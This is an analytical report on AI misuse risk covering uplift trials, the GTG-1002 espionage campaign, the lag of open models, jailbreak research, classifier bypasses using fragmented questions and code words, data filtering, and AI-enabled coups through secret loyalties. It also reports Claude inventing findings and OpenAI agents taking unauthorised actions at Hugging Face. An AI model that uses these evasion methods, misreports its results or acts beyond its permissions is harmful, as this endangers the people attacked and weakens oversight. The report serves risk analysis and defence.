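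The laboratory trial compared particular models, used by people with four hours of training in AI, with the internet of mid-2025. It did not test later models. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at questioning them, so the estimate could be too low for an attacker today. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. But the trial may also make an attack look easier than it is, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

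### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Evidence about newer models comes mostly from the companies that make them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

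Anthropic has placed all its 2026 models between its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, but it has become less confident that they fall below CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which people planned a catastrophic biological attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model's help and credible enough to carry out. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification in July, and in September it placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

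These findings don't contradict the laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues tested novices with older models, while CB-1 concerns people who already have some technical training. The two also rest on different kinds of evidence. Companies use thresholds to help decide which safeguards a model needs, so it makes sense to treat a model as having crossed one before anybody has proved that it has. The CB-1 classification doesn't mean that anyone has made a weapon with a chatbot's help, or that the chance of success has risen by any particular amount.

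The classifications suggest that AI could now be a useful adviser to a small group with some scientific training, if the group can get past the safeguards. A group that wants a new kind of weapon would still need its own experts, though AI might make those experts more productive if the group is well funded. These conclusions depend on Anthropic's judgment of its own products. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined the public evidence behind the September decision and noted that it depended on tests that require a great deal of human work. Such tests are slow to repeat, but Anthropic issued at least three of these classifications in about four months.

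### How quickly a weak result in hacking went out of date

AISI commissioned a similar trial in hacking from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 people into groups with and without AI and gave them three simulated attacks to complete. Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills.

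AI helped novices most at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and enough motivation to carry on. If that also happens outside a trial, AI may increase the number of people who attempt an attack, which is the part of the risk calculation that trials can't measure.

Results from a hacking contest suggest the opposite pattern. In *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the best teams using AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as comparable teams without them, while less skilled teams did worse. But the organisers did not assign AI to teams at random, so the best AI users may simply have been the best hackers. The difference may also come from the tool, since running an agent well takes more skill than asking a chatbot for advice.

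RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available in April. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it plain instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program froze. People in the RAND trial had eight hours and a chatbot, and almost never solved the harder challenges.

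The weak result was therefore already out of date when it appeared. The models had improved, and people had begun using them as agents that do the work rather than as chatbots that give advice. When the agent does nearly everything, a novice's chance of success approaches the agent's own. Sperisen and colleagues showed that these challenges no longer required the skill that people had lacked in 2025. They did not run a second trial with volunteers, so they did not measure how many novices could install the agent and keep it running.

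Biology may not change in the same way as hacking, because somebody still has to do the physical work in a laboratory, whereas a hacking agent can carry out its whole plan on computers. The RAND results are a good reason not to rely on an old trial, but they don't justify assuming that novices in a laboratory have become as successful as novices with a hacking agent.

### Attacks on practice networks

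The RAND challenges were fairly short, but AISI has also tested whether models can carry out longer attacks on simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a network called The Last Ones, which can be captured in 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to capture it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

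The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the first success could be repeated.

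These networks were easier targets than many real ones. The models began with access to the network, no defenders were trying to stop them, and setting off alarms had no consequences. An attacker can keep trying on an undefended network until the agent gets through, whereas alert staff may end the attack after the first failure. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, three attempts give about a 66% chance that at least one works.

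The results imply that a human attacker who has already got into a small, poorly protected network could sometimes leave the rest of the attack to an agent. They provide little evidence about whether the attacker could get into a bank's network.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies GPT-6 Astra, which is unrelated to the risk framework of the same name, as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cyber-security. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

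In tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Finding such flaws normally takes skills that few people have, so an attacker with full access to Astra could do without some of those experts. This is more serious uplift than saving a novice a few hours, because it could give even a capable group an ability it lacked.

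But the tests are OpenAI's own, and they measure the model's capability, not the success of people using it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later with stronger protections against misuse, so ordinary customers don't have the same tool as the testers. OpenAI also lists unauthorised harmful actions by the model itself, like those OpenAI's agents took at Hugging Face, as a separate danger from the same ability. How long restricted access keeps such abilities away from attackers depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. According to AISI, their lag behind the best closed models in cyber tasks had narrowed by early 2026.

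### A real espionage campaign

In the best-described real case, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic detected this in September 2025, before AISI's network tests and OpenAI's tests of Astra. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the group to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

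The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

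Anthropic calls this a fundamental shift in how attackers use AI, but it's hard to say how much Claude helped the group. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professional, and states ran successful espionage campaigns long before language models existed. The group mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools, so it probably gained labour more than new abilities. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain must have been smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims.

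Anthropic adds that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign doesn't show this, because the attackers were experienced, but the later RAND results make it much more plausible. The account also comes from the company whose product the attackers used. Anthropic could see what they did with Claude, but not what they did with other tools or how the campaign would have gone without AI.

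Anthropic has since reported many other groups. Malpedia, a reference site on malicious software, lists more than 30 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The length of this list is good evidence that attackers find language models useful. But it doesn't measure extra harm, because a fraudster who uses Claude to write emails is listed whether Claude doubles his income or only saves him an hour a week.

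### Whether another kind of AI would help as much

None of these studies compared a language model with an equally capable AI of another kind. The internet-only groups show what people can do without the model, but a choice between paradigms depends on what they could do with the AI that developers would have built instead. If p₀ is a person's chance of success with no advanced AI, the share of a language model's uplift that the alternative would also provide is

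shared uplift = (p with the alternative − p₀) ÷ (p with the language model − p₀)

This share probably varies a great deal with the attacker. Suppose two systems are equally good at breaking into networks, but the first is a language agent that accepts instructions in plain English and the second needs a specialist to set it up. A novice might succeed 5% of the time alone, 10% with the second system and 60% with the language agent. The second system then provides 5 of the language agent's 55 percentage points of uplift, or 9%. For an expert, the success rates might be 40%, 75% and 80%, which would make the share 35 of 40 points, or 88%.

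The evidence loosely fits this pattern. Sperisen and colleagues succeeded with plain instructions, and the novices in the earlier RAND trial benefited most from help getting started. Both kinds of use depend on a system that understands ordinary language. A state group could manage with a much clumsier system. GTG-1002, for example, had already built software that broke its attacks into separate technical tasks, similar to how a collection of narrow services would work. A newly discovered browser flaw is equally dangerous whatever kind of AI finds it.

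In biology, a system's usefulness to an attacker depends more on where its knowledge comes from. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly asked questions, so a predictor that answered equally well but could not act would probably have helped them about as much. A system trained only on games would have had no information about laboratories. If its developers added that information by training it on scientific writing and let people question it in English, they would recreate much of what makes a language model useful to an attacker.

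## How far capability spreads and who could misuse it

People can misuse an AI capability only once it reaches them in a form they can use. How much people misuse language models therefore depends partly on how fast capabilities spread beyond the companies that first create them, and on who the new users are.

### Four stages of spread

A capability spreads when somebody trains a model that has it, obtains the weights of an existing model, alters those weights, or uses the model through its developer's service. With language models, training such a model is very hard, but the other three can be easy.

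Ord thinks training a leading model now takes so much computing power that nobody can run a laboratory aiming at AGI as a nonprofit or as a rich company's side project. Laboratories that were once quite academic depend on corporate partners, who want products quickly and more say over the research. High training costs also tend to leave a market with few companies. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared training a model to writing a word processor. The first copy is very expensive and the rest cost almost nothing, so the best product can take most of the market while the third-best struggles to find customers. A brain-like system that needed little computing power would remove the barrier of high training costs.

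Companies that follow the leaders can reach similar capability with less computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it calls this figure speculative. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model it released less than six months later, in January 2026. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and GPT-5 scored 150, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Even the smaller amount of computation is far beyond what an individual could afford, but more companies can afford it. Followers can also save effort through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

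Model weights are a file that is easy to copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. A thief who steals closed weights escapes the same controls but may keep the file private, in which case the capability spreads to far fewer people.

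Altering the weights to remove refusals is also fairly cheap, but attackers may not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model, in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but government testers have found similar results with other open models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking at all.

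Using a model through a service is the easiest of the four because it takes only a browser, a subscription and the ability to write a sentence.

### How long open models take to catch up

The most capable models have so far had closed weights. The time open models take to match them is a rough measure of how long developers can control who uses a new capability.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because a closed model can be somewhat better and still count as matched. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% range 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5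 and GPT-5.5.

AISI made a similar comparison for hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

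Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source software, has since made its own estimates in *The state of open source AI* (2026). So have Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, and the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source and date | What it compares | Estimated lag |
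|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |

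Some of the variation comes from measuring at different times. Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and no better open model had appeared.

The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Companies can tune their models to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, though, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. Companies keep some of their best closed models unreleased, so no public comparison includes them.

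A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, closed models that are L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. This helps explain why CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models even though AISI put it only months behind.

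Attackers, however, only need a model that is good enough for their target. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, could also build complete attacks on its own. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, so it may not have fully matched Mythos Preview, but it was still far more capable than anything an attacker could have downloaded a year earlier.

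### What it costs to use a capability

The largest open models are much too big for a home computer, but people can rent the hardware to run them. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). On these figures, a capability that first appears in a closed service might be free to download after three to seven months and run on a gaming computer after a year. Epoch's estimate concerns performance on tests, and a small model might do worse at a long attack.

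Estimates of how quickly costs fall differ widely. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the cost of running a given model might fall tenfold each year, though he added that the true figure was probably a little lower. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, or 2.5 times less. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or about 45 times less.

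Neither ratio measures technical progress well, because both compare advertised prices, which include each company's profit margin. AISI also ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker cares about the price whatever the reason for it, but also about the result. On AISI's long network attack, V4-Pro cost about $1.19 per attempt, compared with $85 for the Claude models, but it got less far than a Claude model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

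Ord warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that these prices will eventually stop falling, and nobody knows at what level. He also thought the strongest performance might become much harder for ordinary people to get, because companies were improving their models by having them compute for longer on each task. A company pays for training once, but this extra computation adds a cost every time the model does a task.

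Suppose a company could reach a certain level of ability with 10,000 times more training computation, but reaches it by having the system think longer instead. Ord estimates that each use then costs 10,000 times as much, so a system that might have cost $1 an hour costs $10,000. Even if the price fell tenfold every year, it would take three years to reach $10. Until then, only rich customers, governments and the company itself could use the system much. Stolen or published weights would also be less valuable, because anyone who obtained them would have to supply the computing power. Ord was less sure about attackers with plenty of computing power, since they might get much more out of weights that are already public.

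Extra computation also helps models in hacking tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which measured how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, or pieces of words, and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million.

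But these amounts of computation are not expensive enough to keep many attackers out. Each $85 attempt in AISI's test could use up to 100 million tokens, ten times the larger budget in the Lyptus study. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. That price might deter a teenager, but a criminal group could easily pay it. Ord's barrier would protect people better if the most dangerous projects needed millions of dollars of computation. Designing a new pathogen might need that much, but most hacking doesn't seem to.

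### Why the number of people matters

Very few people want to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon, but Ord worries that as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. The number of people with this ability was already growing before language models, because people with less skill and simpler laboratories could repeat the latest breakthroughs in biotechnology soon after they were made. He thinks language models are speeding up this growth.

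The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this idea to an extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments might have tried to suppress the discovery, but others could have rediscovered it. The very few people willing to cause an explosion would still have destroyed cities.

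He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely by default. The default is a world much like today's, where police cannot reliably prevent dangerous acts by individuals, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some would be willing to destroy civilisation. As with Nielsen's recipes for ruin, nobody knows whether an equivalent of easy nukes exists, but if one does, AI could help people find it.

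A simple formula shows why rare motives offer little protection in a large population. Suppose N people have a capability, and each independently has a probability q of trying to cause a catastrophe with it over some period. The chance that one particular person doesn't try is 1 − q, and the chance that none of them tries is (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one person tries is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

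If q is one in a million, the formula gives these results.

| People with the capability | Chance that at least one tries | Average number who try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The chance of at least one misuse attempt at first grows in proportion to the number of people who have the capability. As that number increases, the chance levels off near 100%, but the average number of attempts keeps rising. The chance of at least one attempt is the better guide to risk if a single attempt could end civilisation, while the number of attempts is better for attacks that each do limited damage.

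The one-in-a-million value for q is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If q were one in a billion, the chance of an attempt among a million people would be only 0.1%. Nobody has a good way to measure a motive this rare, especially since many people who say they want to destroy the world would never try.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats people as independent, but they copy one another and join movements. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a violent movement takes hold and raises q to one in 100,000, and that otherwise nobody tries anything. The average q is still one in a million, but among a million people the chance of at least one attempt falls from 63% to about 10%, because the attempts come in clusters. If the movement does appear, there will be about ten attempts, which is much worse for defenders who can handle only one or two at a time. Imitation can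 also raise the average, if one well-publicised attack gives other people the idea.

The formula also assumes everyone with access is equally able to succeed. Suppose 10,000 specialists would each succeed half the time if they tried, while a million novices would succeed 1% of the time. If each person's chance of trying, q, is one in a million, the specialists alone create a 0.5% chance of a successful attack. Adding the novices raises this to about 1.5%, so a population about a hundred times larger only triples the risk. But if AI lifted the novices' success rate to 10%, the total would rise to about 10%. Wider access is therefore most dangerous when the AI also gives unskilled people a lot of uplift. The trials described earlier found such uplift for some hacking and computer-based biology tasks, but not clearly for laboratory work.

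The formula also assumes that defences stay the same as the capability spreads. If defenders learned to stop nine out of ten attempts before a million people gained access, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded would fall from 63% to about 10%, assuming every attempt would otherwise succeed. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare in this way, and the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview helped people find show that defenders can use that time.

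Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, another commentator in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

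Epoch AI's Firefox result supports Papadatos on this point. The developers had already fixed the flaws, but attackers could use the published fixes to find them, and users were exposed until they received the update. Delangue's argument is stronger for organisations like his own, which have skilled staff who can respond during an attack. In biology, developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than installing an update, so a few months of warning would help less.

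### Four kinds of actor

The formula counts people as if each acted alone, but attackers also include organisations, which differ in their goals and capabilities.

| Actor | Usual aims | Resources | Likely scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Very varied; a few want mass death | Little money and usually little expertise | Mostly small, but very large if one cheap act is enough |
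| Criminal groups | Money | Some expertise, and money for tools and computation | Many victims, mostly with losses they can recover from |
| States | Spying, repression, war | Experts, laboratories, armies and sometimes their own models | Up to whole populations |
| AI developers | Mostly commercial; a few people might seek power | The newest models, without refusals, and vast computing power | Possibly lasting control of a country |

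Lone individuals fit the formula most closely. They have the most to gain from a cheap, open model, because it can supply expertise that nobody else would give them. They are also the hardest to deter, since some expect to die in the attack. Most lone attackers have so far lacked the means to kill very large numbers of people, and easy nukes would be so dangerous because they would provide those means.

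Criminal groups can already pay for computation and buy stolen passwords, so AI mainly lets them attack more people at lower cost. Most have no reason to cause a catastrophe. A ransomware gang, for example, needs its victims to survive and pay. A few organised groups, however, want to kill large numbers of people. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but the attack killed far fewer people than a working biological weapon could have. If AI can fill gaps in its expertise, a group like this may be more dangerous than a lone attacker or an ordinary gang.

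The richest states depend least on open weights because they can train their own models or try to steal others'. Smaller states gain more from being able to download a model for free. Fear of retaliation restrains governments more than it restrains someone who wants to die, but governments also have reasons for violence that individuals lack. Bostrom describes a second kind of vulnerable world, in which a few powerful countries can each destroy the others and are safer if they strike first. Keeping the technology away from everyone else would not remove this danger, because it comes from the incentives of those few countries.

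Developers have access to a capability before it spreads. 80,000 Hours' interview with Ord describes how large this advantage could become if performance depends on computation at the time of use. A company could use a million times the usual amount of computation on one of its own tasks, and outsiders might not notice because this would still be a small part of the company's total. Ord is more concerned about such use inside a company, or by its government, than about rich customers buying better performance on the open market.

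### How restricting access can concentrate power

The most detailed study of this last danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They note that anyone who seizes power today needs help from many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI systems that could do these jobs would weaken that protection.

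Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him, leaving fewer people who might refuse an illegal order. A developer could build secret loyalties into AI systems across the army and government, which would appear to serve the public until one person told them to act. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The first two are misuse through the alignment target, because the AI would do exactly what the person it was built to obey wanted. The third follows directly from limiting a powerful capability to a few people.

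Giving a dangerous capability to ten people instead of a million almost eliminates the chance that a lone attacker gets it, but those ten may be tempted to use it to take over a country. Somebody who succeeds at that gains wealth and power, whereas hardly anyone would benefit from a pandemic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the ten has a one in 1,000 chance of attempting a coup. The chance that at least one tries is then about 1%, the same as if 10,000 people each had a one in a million chance of attempting a catastrophic attack.

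Whether an attempt at misuse succeeds depends on what everyone else can do. Ten people in one company with the country's only advanced AI would be much harder to stop than ten people spread across rival companies, a court and a parliament, each with AI of similar strength. The risk of a coup therefore depends more on how independent the people with access are than on how many there are. Nearly the reverse is true of bioweapons, because each additional group with access might include someone who wants to use one, and rival groups cannot undo a pandemic once it has started.

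Publishing a model's weights gives only limited protection against a coup. A government's opponents could download a model a few months behind the best one, but they would not have a developer's computing power or its newest systems. If AI were improving quickly, a few months' lead might be enough to win. Open weights would still help journalists and other companies look for abuses, and would make a population less dependent on one supplier, but they would also give the capability to every lone attacker and criminal group at once. Davidson and colleagues instead favour sharing advanced capabilities among several independent institutions, which would help more people resist a coup without enabling everyone to cause a catastrophe.

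## Which of the two risks is easier to reduce

The harm AI does depends on how dangerous the AI is to begin with and on what people do to prevent that harm. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a serious fire each year and a 3% chance of a landslide. Sprinklers and alarms would cut the fire risk to 1% at little cost, but nothing the town can afford would prevent a landslide. Once the town installs the sprinklers and alarms, the landslide becomes the larger risk.

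The same reasoning applies to paradigms. Suppose paradigm A is prone to misuse and paradigm B to misalignment. The numbers in the table are invented. Each total is the sum of the two risks, which is accurate enough when both are small.

| | Paradigm A | Paradigm B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk before safeguards | 8% | 2% |
| Misalignment risk before safeguards | 2% | 6% |
| Total before safeguards | 10% | 8% |
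| Total if safeguards remove three quarters of misuse risk and one quarter of misalignment risk | 3.5% | 5% |
| Total if safeguards remove one quarter of misuse risk and three quarters of misalignment risk | 6.5% | 3% |

Before any measures to reduce risk, Paradigm A is more dangerous than the other paradigm. After them, it is safer if misuse is easier to reduce, but more than twice as dangerous if misalignment is easier to reduce. Residual risk is what remains after the measures that people are likely to take, so a cheap safeguard that half the industry ignores may reduce it less than an expensive one that the law requires.

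### Refusals, classifiers and monitoring

Customers use a hosted model through its developer's service and never get its weights. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and can also screen conversations and ban people who keep making such requests.

AISI's testers have got past these safeguards in every system they have tried. They look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. But finding jailbreaks is getting harder. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a similar change in the time needed, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

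Davies, who leads AISI's team of simulated attackers, found that more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, with differences in capability explaining only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that the differences usually come from how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. This is encouraging because companies can improve their protection without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. So far they have done so mainly for biology, where jailbreaks took about 5 hours to find, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

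The best-documented safeguards are Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that screen for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, one classifier checked the customer's request and another checked the model's answer. Attackers got past the first by scattering fragments of a question through harmless text, and past the second by having the model answer in code words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request, which makes code words easier to recognise.

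Invited testers searched for a method that would get answers to eight dangerous questions. They found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the newer one in 226,000. The newer system's rate was about half the older one's, though two weaknesses are too few for a precise comparison.

The new classifier took 50% more computation to run, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that uses the model's internal activity and takes very little computation. Only suspicious conversations go on to a stronger check. The final system needs about one fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. On real traffic it flagged one exchange in 2,000, compared with about one in 260 for an earlier system, so it should obstruct far fewer honest scientists. After more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody had found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions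 in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

These are the company's own results, and Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. But a successful attack may leave the attacker with a much less capable assistant. Two of the attacks on the older system cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%.

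Hacking is probably harder to screen, because a company testing its own network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Davies's team had got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours. Monitoring can catch people whom the other safeguards miss. Anthropic detected the espionage group GTG-1002 this way, although the group still broke into a handful of organisations.

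Some companies also leave out protections that their competitors already use. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models to measure the cost to an attacker of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be defeated for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. An attacker can choose the weakest service that meets his needs, so strong safeguards at two companies do little to stop him if a third sells similar help. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already run. The obstacle here is getting companies to adopt known measures, which a law could require.

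### Removing dangerous knowledge

Safeguards on a hosted model don't help once someone else has the weights, because whoever has them can remove the safeguards. Researchers have therefore looked for protection that stays in the weights. The most promising method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep dangerous knowledge out of them. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two words linked to biological weapons, about 8% of the total. A milder one used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than unfiltered models and did as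 well on other topics. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models that were given safeguards after training.

This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable text could undo the filtering for less than $100 in computing time. Getting the text may be harder, since the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make. But a filtered model can also use dangerous information that it finds with a search tool or receives in a prompt, and none of the defences in the experiment withstood an attack that combined this with further training.

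Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The resulting models made worse predictions about viruses and nearly the same predictions about everything else, and the gap widened as the models grew. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, so the filter was less thorough than the average suggests. Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

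Filtering may therefore be more useful for hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of the missing material only when a trusted scientist is using the model. An attacker who bypassed the model's refusals would then learn little from it.

They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. If this suspicion is right, developers can't prevent misalignment by deleting every story about a liar from the training data.

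### Locks, screening and patches

Every safeguard on a hosted model depends on keeping the weights secure. But even perfect security helps for only a limited time. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. If that gap holds, an attacker who cannot steal the best model can wait about half a year and download a similar one.

Other defences work whatever model the attacker has. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known pathogens, and software companies can fix flaws before criminals use them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that limits on dangerous materials and equipment protect people from bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. They add that AI can improve the screening of DNA orders and help defenders find software flaws before attackers do.

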